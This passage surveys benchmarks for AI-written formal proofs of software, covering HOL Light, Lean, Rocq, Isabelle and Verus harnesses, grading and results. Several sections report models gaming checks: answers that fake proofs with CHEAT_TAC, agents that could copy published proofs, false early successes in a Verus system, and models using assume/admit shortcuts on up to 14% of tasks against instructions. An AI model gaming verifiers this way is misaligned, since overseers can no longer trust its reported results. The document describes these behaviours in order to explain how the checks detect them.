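!p q. ~(p /\ q) <=> ~p \/ ~q
```

The exclamation mark means "for all". One way to prove it is to call a built-in procedure for statements of this kind:

```ocaml
CONV_TAC TAUT
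```

Another is to look at the possible cases:

```ocaml
REPEAT GEN_TAC THEN ASM_CASES_TAC `p:bool` THEN ASM_REWRITE_TAC[]
```

This script takes arbitrary `p` and `q`, splits the proof into the cases where `p` is true and where it is false, and simplifies both. Both sides of the law reduce to "not q" when `p` is true and to "true" when `p` is false.

The scripts have little in common, but both are valid. A grader that compared answers with the original text would reject at least one of them. For a proof of several hundred lines, it would reject almost every correct answer. The harness therefore runs each answer in HOL Light and does not use the reference proof.

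The reference proofs are public, so contamination is a risk. To make memorized proofs less useful, Rao and colleagues can reword about 70% of the statements. If De Morgan's law were reworded to use `a` and `b` instead of `p` and `q`, the first script would still work, but the second would fail because it splits on `p`, which no longer appears in the goal. Rewording probably helps most with long proofs, which refer to many names and depend on the exact form of the goal. It can't do much about short, general ones.

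### How the harness grades an answer

An entry is a folder with one text file per problem, each containing a tactic. The harness first checks the syntax by compiling each answer in its problem's context. OCaml rejects any name it doesn't recognize, so one misremembered lemma name makes an answer fail. Answers that don't compile count as unsolved.

The harness then runs the rest in HOL Light, with a time limit for each problem. It also does an axiom check. HOL Light itself has only three axioms, but CHEAT_TAC works by adding the current goal as a new one, so the benchmark's own context files bring in many more. The harness therefore compares the axioms before and after it runs the answer. An answer that consists only of CHEAT_TAC would compile and "prove" any theorem, but it would also add an axiom, and the verdict would be CHEATING. (Lean needs different checks, which a later section covers.)

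The time limits are based on how long the reference proofs take to check. Checking times vary so much that a single short limit would make the harness reject valid proofs of the hard theorems, while a single long one could waste hours on every answer that gets stuck. Rao and colleagues ran all the reference proofs three times in the same harness and recorded how long HOL Light took on each, excluding compilation time. Every proof succeeded in all three runs, but some of the heavy ones varied a lot in time.

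They then divided the problems into light and heavy ones and multiplied the recorded times by a safety margin to set the time limits. The margin is larger for heavy problems. No limit is below two minutes or above three hours.

This is generous for most problems. It may not be for the heaviest ones, because their reference proofs already take hours and the cap leaves less extra time for a slower proof. The limits are set in seconds, so an entry could do worse on a slower computer.

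### The GPT-5.3-Codex baseline

Rao and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex at medium and high effort, settings that control how much the model reasons before it answers. In both runs, they gave the model only the goal and collected one answer per problem.

| Category | Problems | Compiled, high effort | Solved, medium effort | Solved, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 562 | 349 | 59 (10.5%) | 66 (11.7%) |
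| Bit vectors | 311 | 140 | 26 (8.4%) | 27 (8.7%) |
| Program state | 552 | 229 | 16 (2.9%) | 28 (5.1%) |
| ARM routines | 437 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| x86 routines | 422 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 2,284 | 766 | 101 (4.4%) | 121 (5.3%) |

About two-thirds of the answers failed the syntax check, 1,541 at medium effort and 1,518 at high effort. Of the 766 high-effort answers that compiled, HOL Light accepted 121, or 16%. The time limits made little difference. If all 47 answers that ran out of time had been valid proofs, the score would have risen from 5.3% to 7.4%.

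The score of zero on whole routines rests on less evidence than the 859 problems suggest. At high effort, only 48 of the answers compiled, six of them for x86. HOL Light ran those 48, and all of them failed. The other 811 did not compile, so their proofs were never checked. Any of them might have contained a sound plan and one wrong name, or no useful idea at all, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases. It does show that GPT-5.3-Codex could not write such a proof blind. Contamination probably didn't help much either, because the reference proofs had been public and the model still failed to reproduce any of them.

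More effort helped most in the program state category, where the number of solved problems rose from 16 to 28. The number of answers that compiled there fell from 235 to 229, so the gain came from better proofs rather than better syntax.

### What changes when the model can test its proofs

GPT-5.3-Codex had to write the whole proof script without seeing what was left to prove after each tactic. A human expert would probably do badly under these rules too, because writing a proof in HOL Light normally means trying a tactic, reading the remaining goals and choosing the next step.

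Kostic and Chapman, both at AWS, describe how engineers used a model in a more ordinary way on the same kind of code. They use the HOL Light processor models and tactics from s2n-bignum to verify two newer cryptographic schemes, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, which should stay secure even against quantum computers. The engineers had written all the HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM by hand, but for ML-DSA they had help from Claude Opus 4.6.

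They began with the number theoretic transform, which speeds up polynomial multiplication. The ML-KEM version for ARM has about 500 lines of code, and its proof has 300 to 400. They showed Claude the ML-KEM code, its proof and the ML-DSA code, and asked for a proof of the ML-DSA code. The two schemes are similar, but ML-DSA has larger coefficients and uses 32-bit machine words instead of 16-bit ones, so copying the old proof would not have been enough. Claude wrote a draft, and one of the engineers debugged it with Claude's help. They finished the proofs for the transform and its inverse in two weeks.

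The next proofs were for rejection sampling, which produces random numbers in a given range by discarding those that fall outside it. The ML-KEM version has 150 lines of code, and its proof has 2,800. This time Claude also had access to a running HOL Light server, so it could test its own steps. An engineer still guided it, and the ML-DSA proof took a week.

Kostic and Chapman used a different model from the baseline, gave it the proof of a similar routine and had an expert on hand. They were not running an experiment, and with all these differences at once, it isn't possible to tell how much each mattered. The second proof went faster than the first even though its ML-KEM counterpart was several times as long. The server may explain that, but the engineers also had more practice with Claude by then. In their May 2026 talk, they still listed proofs without an existing one to follow as a next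 step.

Even so, their account makes the zero weak evidence that language models can't handle this material. s2n-bignum contains many similar routines, because most functions exist for both ARM and x86 and many exist for several elliptic curves, but GPT-5.3-Codex saw none of the related proofs. Models can also write valid HOL Light in other areas. In February 2026, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein pointed to textbook proofs that a language model had translated for the HOL Light repository (Bernstein, 2026).

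More evidence about feedback comes from other proof assistants. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) presents Aria, a system that runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with automatic checks that stop tactics that run forever and reject answers that contain a placeholder or leave out a lemma. The kernel makes the final check. Aria proved every lemma it was given in four collections, three in Rocq and one in Lean, without help from a Rocq expert. This is far above 5.3%, but the lemmas weren't about Amazon's assembly code. At least one collection was also an existing library written by experts, so contamination may have helped.

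The most ambitious example for machine code is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), which verifies xv6, a small operating system from MIT. The work produced as much proof text as a large team would, but took only 102 days. Claude Code wrote most of the proofs in Rocq. Like the theorems in s2n-bignum, the paper's theorems are about the bytes that the processor runs, here 8,725 instructions for RISC-V, a third family of processors. The paper's hardware model also covers interrupts, power failures and several cores running at once, which s2n-bignum's model leaves out.

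The proofs came to about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or more than 180 lines per instruction, compared with 11 for `bignum_copy`. During this work, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6. They planned the agents' approach in detail, were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications, and wrote instructions for the agents that were about three times as long as the paper. A model working on s2n-bignum-bench gets no such guidance, but it gets the finished specification and can use the lemmas that AWS's engineers had already proved.

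Agents have also verified cryptographic code in Verus. The system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) wrote proofs for two libraries in real use without changing the code that runs. People wrote the specifications beforehand. Some of the system's early successes were false, so the developers added checks to block the tricks that produced them.

The rules of s2n-bignum-bench would allow any of these methods. Rao and colleagues host a leaderboard for the results, but they grade only the finished files and let each team decide how to produce them. An agent could use a HOL Light server, make hundreds of attempts and submit only the proof that worked. It could also download AWS's proof from GitHub and submit that. The harness would return OK because the proof is valid and adds no axioms. Rewording the statements makes copying harder for some problems, but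 a score would measure proof writing only if the team kept the agent away from the library's published proofs.

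## Proof obligations generated from operating-system code: NTP4VC

The s2n-bignum engineers wrote their proofs in HOL Light, but people who verify C programs often use an automatic verifier. When its solvers fail, someone has to write a proof or add annotations to the code until the solvers succeed. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linked-list library needed about 600 lines of annotations.

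NTP4VC tests whether language models can prove verification conditions. It has 600 conditions, about a third of them from the Linux kernel and Contiki, an operating system for small embedded devices. In January 2026, no model tested proved more than 3% of the conditions in Lean. In October, EasyProver proved 98%.

### From a loop to verification conditions

Frama-C is a verifier for C. Why3 is a verification platform with its own programming language and connections to several solvers. The programmer writes the specification and loop invariants as comments in the C code, Frama-C translates the program for Why3, and the solvers try to prove the resulting conditions. *ProofCoder* (2026) explains that conditions that need more expressive reasoning can go to a proof assistant instead.

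This C function finds the largest element of an array:

```c
/*@ requires n > 0 && \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= \result;
    ensures \exists integer k; 0 <= k < n && a[k] == \result;
*/
int largest(int *a, int n) {
  int m = a[0];
  int i = 1;
  /*@ loop invariant 1 <= i <= n;
      loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m;
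      loop invariant \exists integer k; 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m;
      loop assigns i, m;
      loop variant n - i;
  */
  while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
    i = i + 1;
  }
  return m;
}
```

The precondition is that the array has at least one element and that the program may read all `n` elements. The first postcondition is that no element is larger than the result, and the second is that the result is one of the elements. Without the second, a function that always returns the largest possible integer would meet the specification.

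The variable `m` holds the largest element so far. The invariant I(i, m) has three parts: `i` is between 1 and `n`, none of the first `i` elements is larger than `m`, and one of them equals `m`.

The tool can't follow the loop pass by pass, because the number of passes depends on `n`. Instead, it checks one arbitrary pass, in which `i` and `m` may be any numbers that satisfy the invariant. It works backwards from the end of the pass, where I(i, m) must hold again. The last line adds 1 to `i`, so I(i + 1, m) must hold just before it. The line above may set `m` to `a[i]`, which gives two cases at the start of the pass. If `a[i] > m`, then I(i + 1, a[i]) must hold, and otherwise I(i + 1, m) must hold. The main conditions are:

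```
entry:         n > 0                              implies  I(1, a[0])
preservation:  I(i, m) and i < n and a[i] > m     implies  I(i + 1, a[i])
               I(i, m) and i < n and a[i] <= m    implies  I(i + 1, m)
exit:          I(i, m) and i >= n                 implies  both postconditions
array bounds:  I(i, m) and i < n                  implies  0 <= i < n
```

The entry condition is true because `a[0]` is the largest element of a prefix that contains only `a[0]`. Preservation has two cases. If `a[i]` is larger than `m`, it is also larger than every earlier element, since those are all at most `m`, so it is the new maximum. Otherwise, `m` is still the maximum.

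When the loop exits, the invariant gives `i <= n` and the false loop condition gives `i >= n`, so `i` equals `n` and "the first `i` elements" means the whole array. The bounds condition, that the program never reads `a[i]` outside the array, follows from `1 <= i` and `i < n`. Other conditions require that the read of `a[0]` is in bounds, that `i + 1` does not overflow, and that `n - i` shrinks on every pass, which proves that the loop ends.

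In Lean, the exit condition and a proof of it could look like this:

```lean
theorem largest_exit (a : Int → Int) (n i m : Int)
    (range : 1 ≤ i ∧ i ≤ n)
    (upper : ∀ k, 0 ≤ k → k < i → a k ≤ m)
    (found : ∃ k, 0 ≤ k ∧ k < i ∧ a k = m)
    (done : ¬ i < n) :
    (∀ k, 0 ≤ k → k < n → a k ≤ m) ∧
    (∃ k, 0 ≤ k ∧ k < n ∧ a k = m) := by
  have h : i = n := by omega
  subst h
  exact ⟨upper, found⟩
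```

The condition is now a statement about numbers, with no loop, and a solver would prove it at once. The conditions in NTP4VC are much longer, averaging 583 terms and about 25 different operations. In the C tasks, `a[i]` becomes a memory address plus an offset, and the condition includes assumptions about which addresses the program may read.

### Choosing the 600 conditions

Half of the tasks come from eight C projects that other people had already verified:

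| Source | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel, library functions | 85 |
| Contiki, linked-list library | 78 |
| Algorithms from the C++ standard library | 53 |
| Linux kernel, a scheduler routine | 24 |
| Contiki, memory allocator | 21 |
| Paparazzi drone autopilot, mathematical library | 16 |
| klibc, string and input/output functions | 14 |
| A parser for X.509 security certificates | 9 |

The C tasks fall into four groups, which match the conditions for the loop above. Of these tasks, 81 are about what a function computes, 81 about loops, 74 about memory access and 64 about invalid operands, such as those that would cause an overflow. The other 300 tasks come from small programs in Why3's own language, including sorting, balanced trees and problems from verification competitions.

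These projects had passed their verifiers' checks, so solvers could already prove almost all of the conditions, partly because the developers had added hints. For example, a binary search for `v` looks at the middle element of a sorted range. In the branch where that element is smaller than `v`, the programmer can assert that every element before it is smaller too. The solver proves this assertion first and then uses it to prove the rest.

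Xu and colleagues removed three kinds of hints: assertions, lemmas, and instructions to apply a lemma. They kept the loop invariants, since Why3 needs them to compute the conditions. Removing a hint shouldn't make a condition unprovable if the hint follows from the premises, but the proof may be much harder to find. On Why3's example programs, the share of conditions that Why3's strongest combination of solvers could prove fell from about 99% to 62%.

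This gave more than 7,500 conditions. Xu and colleagues called a condition hard if five solvers working together could not prove it in ten minutes on a 12-core computer. They took about 1,200 hard conditions and 350 easier ones, and three experts narrowed these down to 600. Of the final tasks, 468 (78%) are hard, and the other 132 were included so that weaker provers could score above zero. The tasks are therefore much harder than the average condition in a verified project.

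A high score would still not mean that a model can verify an operating system. Each task is one condition, and a function is verified only when someone has proved all of its conditions. The model also doesn't have to find the invariants, because people have already written them. In the 18 tasks with floating-point numbers, the conditions model these numbers as exact reals, so a proof doesn't cover rounding errors.

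### The same condition in three languages

Xu and colleagues could not find enough ready-made verification conditions in Lean, which has few mature tools for verifying ordinary programs. Xu (2026) announced the benchmark in a forum post, also titled *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, and objected there that existing Lean benchmarks ignore decades of research on generating such conditions. The team therefore exported conditions from Why3 and translated them into Isabelle, Lean and Rocq.

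NTP4VC translates the conditions with about 800 hand-written rules for each language instead of a language model. Some rules replace a Why3 operation with its counterpart in the proof assistant. Others make the result more natural, for example by turning integers into natural numbers where the proof assistant's users would normally do so. The program also translates the definitions and axioms that a condition depends on.

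NTP4VC checked its translations by running each proof assistant's syntax checker on the results and having three of the experts review rules that others had written. Nobody proved that the three versions of a condition are equivalent. The syntax checks can't detect a change in meaning, so the claim of equivalence rests mainly on the experts' review. The translation also takes one deliberate shortcut, which is to add termination as an axiom when Isabelle or Rocq can't confirm that a recursive function terminates, on the grounds that Why3 has already checked it.

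### The January results

Most models had eight attempts at each task, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They received the statement and the definitions it needs, but they could not test a proof and then revise it. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one valid proof. It also includes hammers, tools that pass a goal to several solvers and turn a successful result into a proof that the proof assistant can check.

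| | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, 8 attempts | 0–1.7% | 0.7–3.3% | 0–6.3% |
| Models trained to write proofs, 8 attempts | 2.2–3.0% | not tested | 11.5% |
| GPT-o4-mini, 1 attempt | 0.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Hammer, no language model | not tested | 5.7% | 18.0% |

The best Lean result, 3.0%, means that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 18 tasks. (Some of the Isabelle figures can't be shares of 600 tasks. For example, the exact figure behind 6.3% is 6.25%, which would be 37.5 tasks. They may come from an earlier version of the benchmark.)

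Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer, did better than every language model, including Minilang, which reached 11.5% and could call Sledgehammer. The two hammers together solved 82 of the C tasks but only 32 of the tasks from small Why3 programs. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned solvers for industrial code and that the small programs need a wider search.

Many of the models' mistakes were basic. At least 24% of the Isabelle proofs had syntax errors, such as a missing parenthesis in a long formula. At least 9% failed because they used a lemma or constant that doesn't exist. GPT-o4-mini often tried to prove a whole condition in Rocq with a tactic called `why3`, which doesn't exist either. In Lean, more than 64% of the proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2 contained sequences of steps that only renamed known facts. The true error rates may be higher, since a proof assistant stops at the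 first error.

### 588 proofs and nine refutations

EasyProver, the system of cooperating agents from Amazon Web Services, attempted all 600 tasks in Lean. Ganguly and colleagues reported that it proved 588 (98.0%) and refuted nine, leaving three unresolved. It therefore resolved 99.5% of all tasks, and it proved 99.5% of the 591 that remain when the nine false conditions are excluded. The January scores count only proofs, so 98.0% is the figure to compare with the earlier 3.0%.

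The later test used a newer model, let it use Lean while it worked, and gave it a much larger budget. The January test had also left out some of the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.5.

Feedback alone was probably not enough. LemmaNet, an agent that looks for helper lemmas, proved 298 of 641 conditions (46%) in another collection made from C programs, according to *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (March 2026). Its success rate on NTP4VC was lower.

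The best evidence on what the system around a model contributes comes from *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), which tested three recent models on 300 of the Lean tasks. Each model worked both in an ordinary coding agent with access to Lean and in the paper's own system, CoCo-Prover. For each open goal, CoCo-Prover decides whether to try automatic tactics, have the model write a proof, look for a helper lemma or review what went wrong.

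| Model | Ordinary coding agent | CoCo-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 85.3% | 89.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 79.7% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.0% | 95.0% |

With an ordinary agent, two of the three models proved about 80% or more of the tasks, so a strong enough model doesn't need a more elaborate system for most of them. The more elaborate system did, however, make a very large difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 300 tasks were the first in alphabetical order, not a random sample, so results for the other half could differ.

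The agent's design also affected results in Isabelle. In *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 31 tasks from the small Why3 programs. The model proved 29 with their agent, AoA, and 15 with an agent from Amazon. Both agents had up to three hours per task and could call Sledgehammer. Amazon's agent edits the proof as text and needs separate steps to check which goals are left. AoA shows the model how each edit changes the open goals, and it uses a proof language that leaves small steps to solvers.

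A larger budget seems to explain less, since Yao and colleagues gave both systems the same spending limits, and on tasks that both solved, CoCo-Prover cost 13% to 44% less than the ordinary agents. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it cost an average of 41 cents per solved task. The AoA team counts about 70,000 goals in the full proof of the seL4 operating system. At 41 cents each, they would cost about $29,000, although this leaves out failed attempts and assumes that seL4's goals are no harder than the solved tasks.

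Newer models with access to Lean probably account for most of the rise since January. These experiments can't show how much comes from the models and how much from Lean access, because none of them tested a January model with the same access or a recent model without it.

### Why would a condition be false?

All the conditions should be true, because the original projects passed their checks and removing hints can't make a true statement false. But the paper warns that a bug in Frama-C, Why3 or the benchmark's own translation could make some tasks unprovable.

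A mistake in the annotations can also produce a false condition. If the programmer leaves `i <= n` out of the invariant for the loop above, the C function still works, but the invariant is too weak. The exit condition is then false because it has to hold even when `i` is `n + 1`, where `m` might be a value from just past the end of the array. This cause is less likely in NTP4VC because a sound solver could not have proved such a condition, so the original project would have failed its checks.

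The translation is a more likely source of errors. For example, `i - 1 < i` is true for every integer but false for the natural number 0, because natural numbers can't be negative and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. A translation rule that turned integers into natural numbers without allowing for this could make true conditions false in every task it was applied to.

Checking the same conditions in Isabelle and Rocq could help find the cause. If a condition is false in Lean but provable in Isabelle and Rocq, the Lean translation is probably at fault. If it is false in all three, the error more likely comes from Why3, Frama-C or the original project. Until someone traces the nine conditions back to their source, they are not evidence of bugs in Linux or Contiki.

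A faulty translation could also affect the 588 proofs. If it introduced axioms that contradict each other, a model could prove any statement that depends on them, true or false. The axiom check would not catch this if the benchmark allows those axioms.

Even if the three unresolved conditions are also false, only 2% of the tasks are faulty in this way. In VERINA, Aristotle refuted 23 of the 189 theorems, or 12%. Xu and colleagues anticipated such errors and said they would repair or remove faulty NTP4VC tasks.

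## Proofs that depend on a whole repository: VeriSoftBench, VeruSAGE-Bench and Dalek Bench

Each NTP4VC task is a single condition that comes with the definitions it needs. In a large verified project, a proof may use dozens of definitions and lemmas from other files, most of which exist only in that project. VeriSoftBench and Dalek Bench, both in Lean, and VeruSAGE-Bench, in Verus, take their tasks from such projects. When they appeared, the best scores were 41% on VeriSoftBench, 94% on VeruSAGE-Bench and 17% on a sample of Dalek Bench, but the models tested were different and received very different amounts of help.

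### Why a proof is hard to take out of its project

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSoftBench*, give the example of a theorem about a small programming language. Its main claim is:

```lean
cexec s c s' → star red (c, s) (.SKIP, s')
```

Here `c` is a command in the small language, and `s` and `s'` are stores, which record the value of each variable. The left side means that running `c` from store `s` ends in store `s'`. On the right, `red` is a single step of execution, `star` allows any number of steps, and `.SKIP` is a command with nothing left to do. The theorem connects two definitions of running a program, one that gives only the final result and one that goes step by step.

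Lean has no built-in meaning for any of these names. The file containing the theorem also defines the syntax and rules of the small language, while another file defines `star` and contains lemmas about it. A natural proof goes by induction on how `c` ran. If `c` consists of one command followed by another, the proof needs a separate lemma showing that the first command can still take its steps when the second comes after it. The model must either find this lemma in the project or prove it.

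On average, a VeriSoftBench theorem and its proof refer directly to about 14 definitions and lemmas outside their own file. These depend on others, which brings the total to about 49. The average for VERINA is three. The dependencies form chains at least five layers deep for about half of the theorems and more than 12 layers deep for about a tenth.

Rust projects have the same problem. *RAG-Verus* (2025) examined 383 functions that needed proofs in VeriSMo, a security module verified in Verus, and 331 of the proofs depended on other functions.

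### How VeriSoftBench selects and packages its tasks

The 500 tasks in VeriSoftBench come from 23 public Lean projects on subjects such as compilers, type systems, cryptographic protocols and tools for verification itself. Xin and colleagues kept a theorem only if it met four conditions:

- Its proof has no placeholders, and neither do the proofs of the lemmas it uses.
- The file still compiles when `sorry` replaces the proof.
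- Lean's standard automatic tactics can't prove the theorem by themselves.
- The theorem refers to at least one definition from the project.

They then chose 500 of the remaining theorems to get a mix of subjects, proof lengths and numbers of dependencies. The median project contributed 8.6% of its eligible theorems.

A proof that works in one version of Lean may fail in the next. Xin and colleagues therefore took each task from a fixed commit, a saved state of the project, and checked answers with the version of Lean that the project used. They did not rewrite any definitions to make the theorems easier to separate from the projects.

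The model sees the definitions that come before the theorem in its file, plus one of two selections from the rest of the project. The *curated* context has the definitions and lemmas from other files that the reference proof uses, and any definitions these depend on. It averages about 5,400 tokens in most projects. A real user wouldn't have this list, since it comes from the finished proof. The *full* context has every definition and lemma in the project, without proofs.

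For the two largest projects, the full context averages 2.9 million tokens, which is more than fits in the models' context windows. In these cases, the harness includes the curated items first and fills the remaining space with other material. The model never has to search outside the provided context for a relevant lemma, so the full setting is still easier than working on a huge project without help.

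Both settings leave out the lemmas that come earlier in the theorem's own file, even if the reference proof uses them. The model has to do without them or prove its own versions.

### Generating, checking and repairing

For each task, a general-purpose model writes eight proofs. The harness puts each one into the original file and compiles it, with a 300-second limit. If a proof fails, the model gets the error message, the lines that caused it and the goals still open, and it can revise the proof up to three times. This allows up to 32 versions per task, and the task counts as solved if any of them passes. The model can't search the project or run Lean on its own.

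| | Curated context | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that provers built for mathematics do poorly on software projects. Their main evidence is the low score of Goedel-Prover-V2, which had eight attempts without the repair rounds. They did not try to separate the possible causes of that score.

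Harmonic's Aristotle, another specialized prover, did well. It needs a compiled project and a particular version of Lean's mathematics library, so Xin and colleagues adapted 100 of the tasks for it. In the adapted tasks, it could also use the earlier lemmas in the theorem's file. Aristotle solved 69 of these tasks, and Gemini solved 65 under the same conditions. Goedel-Prover-V2's poor result therefore seems specific to that model rather than typical of specialized provers.

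Tasks with longer chains of dependencies were also harder. With the curated context, Gemini solved 38.0% of the tasks with one to three layers of dependencies, 25.5% of those with four to six, and 21.1% of those with seven or more. (All three rates are below Gemini's overall 41.0%, so they must leave out some tasks or come from a different run.) The pattern also holds within projects, though more weakly, so a tendency for harder projects to have longer chains doesn't fully explain it. The number of layers predicted failure better than the length of the reference proof did.

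The third observation is that choosing the right definitions and lemmas for the model helps, but Gemini still failed on 59% of the tasks with this curated context. About half of its failures began with an error about an unknown name, usually because Gemini had referred to a lemma or definition that doesn't exist. The share was almost the same in both settings, so giving Gemini a shorter list of definitions and lemmas did not stop it from inventing names.

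### Extra material and missing lemmas

The full context lowered Gemini's score by only 6.2 percentage points, although it is about eight times as long as the curated context in most projects and hundreds of times as long in the two largest. The drop may be small partly because the extra material includes useful patterns. For example, one task is to prove the theorem `soundness_to_u32`, and the full context includes the similar `soundness_to_u64`, which the reference proof doesn't use.

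The missing lemmas mattered much more. When Xin and colleagues removed the same-file lemmas again on the 100 adapted tasks, Gemini's score fell from 65% to 41%. The model sees only the lemmas' statements, not their proofs. The statements help because they divide the proof into smaller steps, each of which the model can use as a fact.

### VeruSAGE-Bench: 849 tasks from verified Rust systems

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of lemmas on a larger scale, using 849 tasks from eight Rust projects that experts had verified in Verus. The projects include a memory allocator, a key-value store, two projects that verify operating-system code, and Anvil, which verifies cluster-management software.

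Each task is to prove one function or lemma. Yang and colleagues made Verus log everything it used to verify the function, then put that code into a single file. They removed the proofs from this file and set Verus to assume that every other function meets its specification, so the model only has to prove the target function.

The average file in VeruSAGE-Bench has 954 lines, including 498 lines of specification. Files in three earlier Verus benchmarks average between 8 and 25 lines of specification. Most of the work in the VeruSAGE-Bench proofs is choosing and combining lemmas. Loop invariants make up less than 2% of the original proofs, compared with 64% in VerusBench, a set of small exercises.

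Yang and colleagues ran the models in two kinds of agent. One was an ordinary coding agent with a short prompt, a copy of Verus and its standard library, and a program that checks for cheating. It worked in a container with no proofs from the project and decided when to stop. The other was a custom agent, in which a planner read the errors and picked one of more than 16 specialized agents, such as those for induction or arithmetic. The custom agent was limited to 20 steps or 20 minutes.

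| | Ordinary coding agent | Custom agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | 45% |
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |

The custom agent helped the weaker models, which made many syntax errors, but hindered the stronger ones. On one task from the memory allocator, Sonnet 4.5 went through ten small steps with the custom agent and ran out of time. With the ordinary agent, it wrote 53 lines of changes and finished in two and a half minutes.

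For 460 of the tasks, the original proof uses helper lemmas. The normal version of a task keeps their statements, and a harder version removes them. Without the statements, Sonnet 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 71% to 57%, and Opus 4.5's fell from 92% to 87%. Opus can evidently find most of the missing steps, but this is expensive. It spent an average of $52 on each task without lemmas, compared with $13.65 on a normal task. (The second figure covers all 849 tasks, including easier ones, so the true increase is probably smaller.)

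Opus struggled most with the Anvil controller, where it proved 83% of the normal tasks but only 41% of those without lemmas, at $96 each. These proofs often need an *inductive invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. If the property that engineers care about is not inductive, the prover must find a stronger one that is. Yang and colleagues found that the models had trouble doing this.

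Each VeruSAGE-Bench task is a single file, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find what it needs in a large project. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark that does, RVBench, which has 755 tasks from four Verus projects with their files left unchanged. According to Yang and colleagues, a system that searched these projects for relevant code and similar proofs succeeded on fewer than 20% of the tasks, but it used GPT-4o, a much older model.

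Yang and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 attempt five of their tasks inside the original projects. It proved four, at about twice the usual cost. On the fifth, which it had solved as a single file, it reached its token limit after running for an hour and costing more than $40. Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate.

A real project can also help a model, because it contains other proofs to imitate. In Atmosphere, one of the operating-system projects, the developers had nearly finished the proofs for 17 functions. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of them when it could see the partial proofs, but only six when it started from scratch.

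### What changes with an automatic verifier

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31.2% on VeriSoftBench and 94% on VeruSAGE-Bench. The missing lemmas explain little of this gap, since Opus still proved 87% of the Verus tasks without them. More of the gap probably comes from the agent, which could run Verus without limit. Even Sonnet 4.5 rarely succeeded on its first try. The solver probably helps too, as it does in Dafny. No experiment has separated these causes, and the two benchmarks also use different theorems.

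When a proof relies on a solver, the model must guess which facts the solver needs, and models tend to supply too many. The median successful proof by Sonnet 4.5 added 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human proof of the same function. In one example from Atmosphere, 16 of the lines Sonnet 4.5 added were unnecessary because Verus could derive the result from a single library lemma.

Failures can also be harder to diagnose than in Lean. Opus gave up on one Anvil task after spending more than $500, and its only explanation was that the solver could not connect the facts.

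Grading also works differently in Verus, which has no kernel to check proofs. Its `assume` and `admit` commands make it accept a claim without proof, and programmers can tell it to skip the body of a function. VeruSAGE-Bench therefore needs its separate cheating checker, which looks for these shortcuts and for changes to the code or specification. Without access to this checker, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%, even though the prompt forbade it. When the models could run the checker on their own answers, the rates fell below 1.5%.

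### Dalek Bench: proving the lemmas as well

Dalek Bench makes the model prove the project's lemmas, which VeruSAGE-Bench lets it use without proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) builds Dalek Bench from a public project that verifies curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that the messaging app Signal uses. The project uses Aeneas to translate the Rust code into Lean, as AEGIS does, and then proves that the translated functions are correct (Beneficial AI Foundation, *Curve25519-dalek*).

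Each of the 190 tasks has one main theorem about a Rust function. The model gets a small Lean project with the files the theorem needs and a worksheet to fill in. In 149 of the tasks, the worksheet also lists helper lemmas from the original proof, each with `sorry` in place of its proof. The median task has ten of these lemmas, and the largest has 179.

The helpers show the model how to divide up the proof, but an answer must prove every helper as well as the main theorem to pass. The grader also runs an axiom check and rejects any answer that relies on the original proofs of the helpers. Requiring every proof makes the scoring harsh. If a model had a 90% chance of proving each statement, independently of the others, it would complete a task with ten helpers and a main theorem only 31% of the time.

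Tan tested GPT-5.3 Codex on a sample of 30 tasks. It solved three when it wrote proofs and repaired them from the error messages, at a total cost of $8.75. With tools for searching libraries and inspecting open goals, it solved five at a cost of $208, though a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

Tan's own system splits a proof into smaller goals and works on each separately. It solved 18 of 26 difficult Vericoding tasks, compared with 12 for simple repair. On Dalek Bench, it had solved only two of the 30 when Tan reported the results, before the run had finished. Tan found that it often used its budget on splits that did not lead to a proof.

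A model that proves nine of ten helpers gets the same zero as one that proves none, so the 17% pass rate doesn't show how much of the work GPT-5.3 Codex could do. A score based on the total of 5,123 statements would be more informative.

### Code that people wrote to be verified

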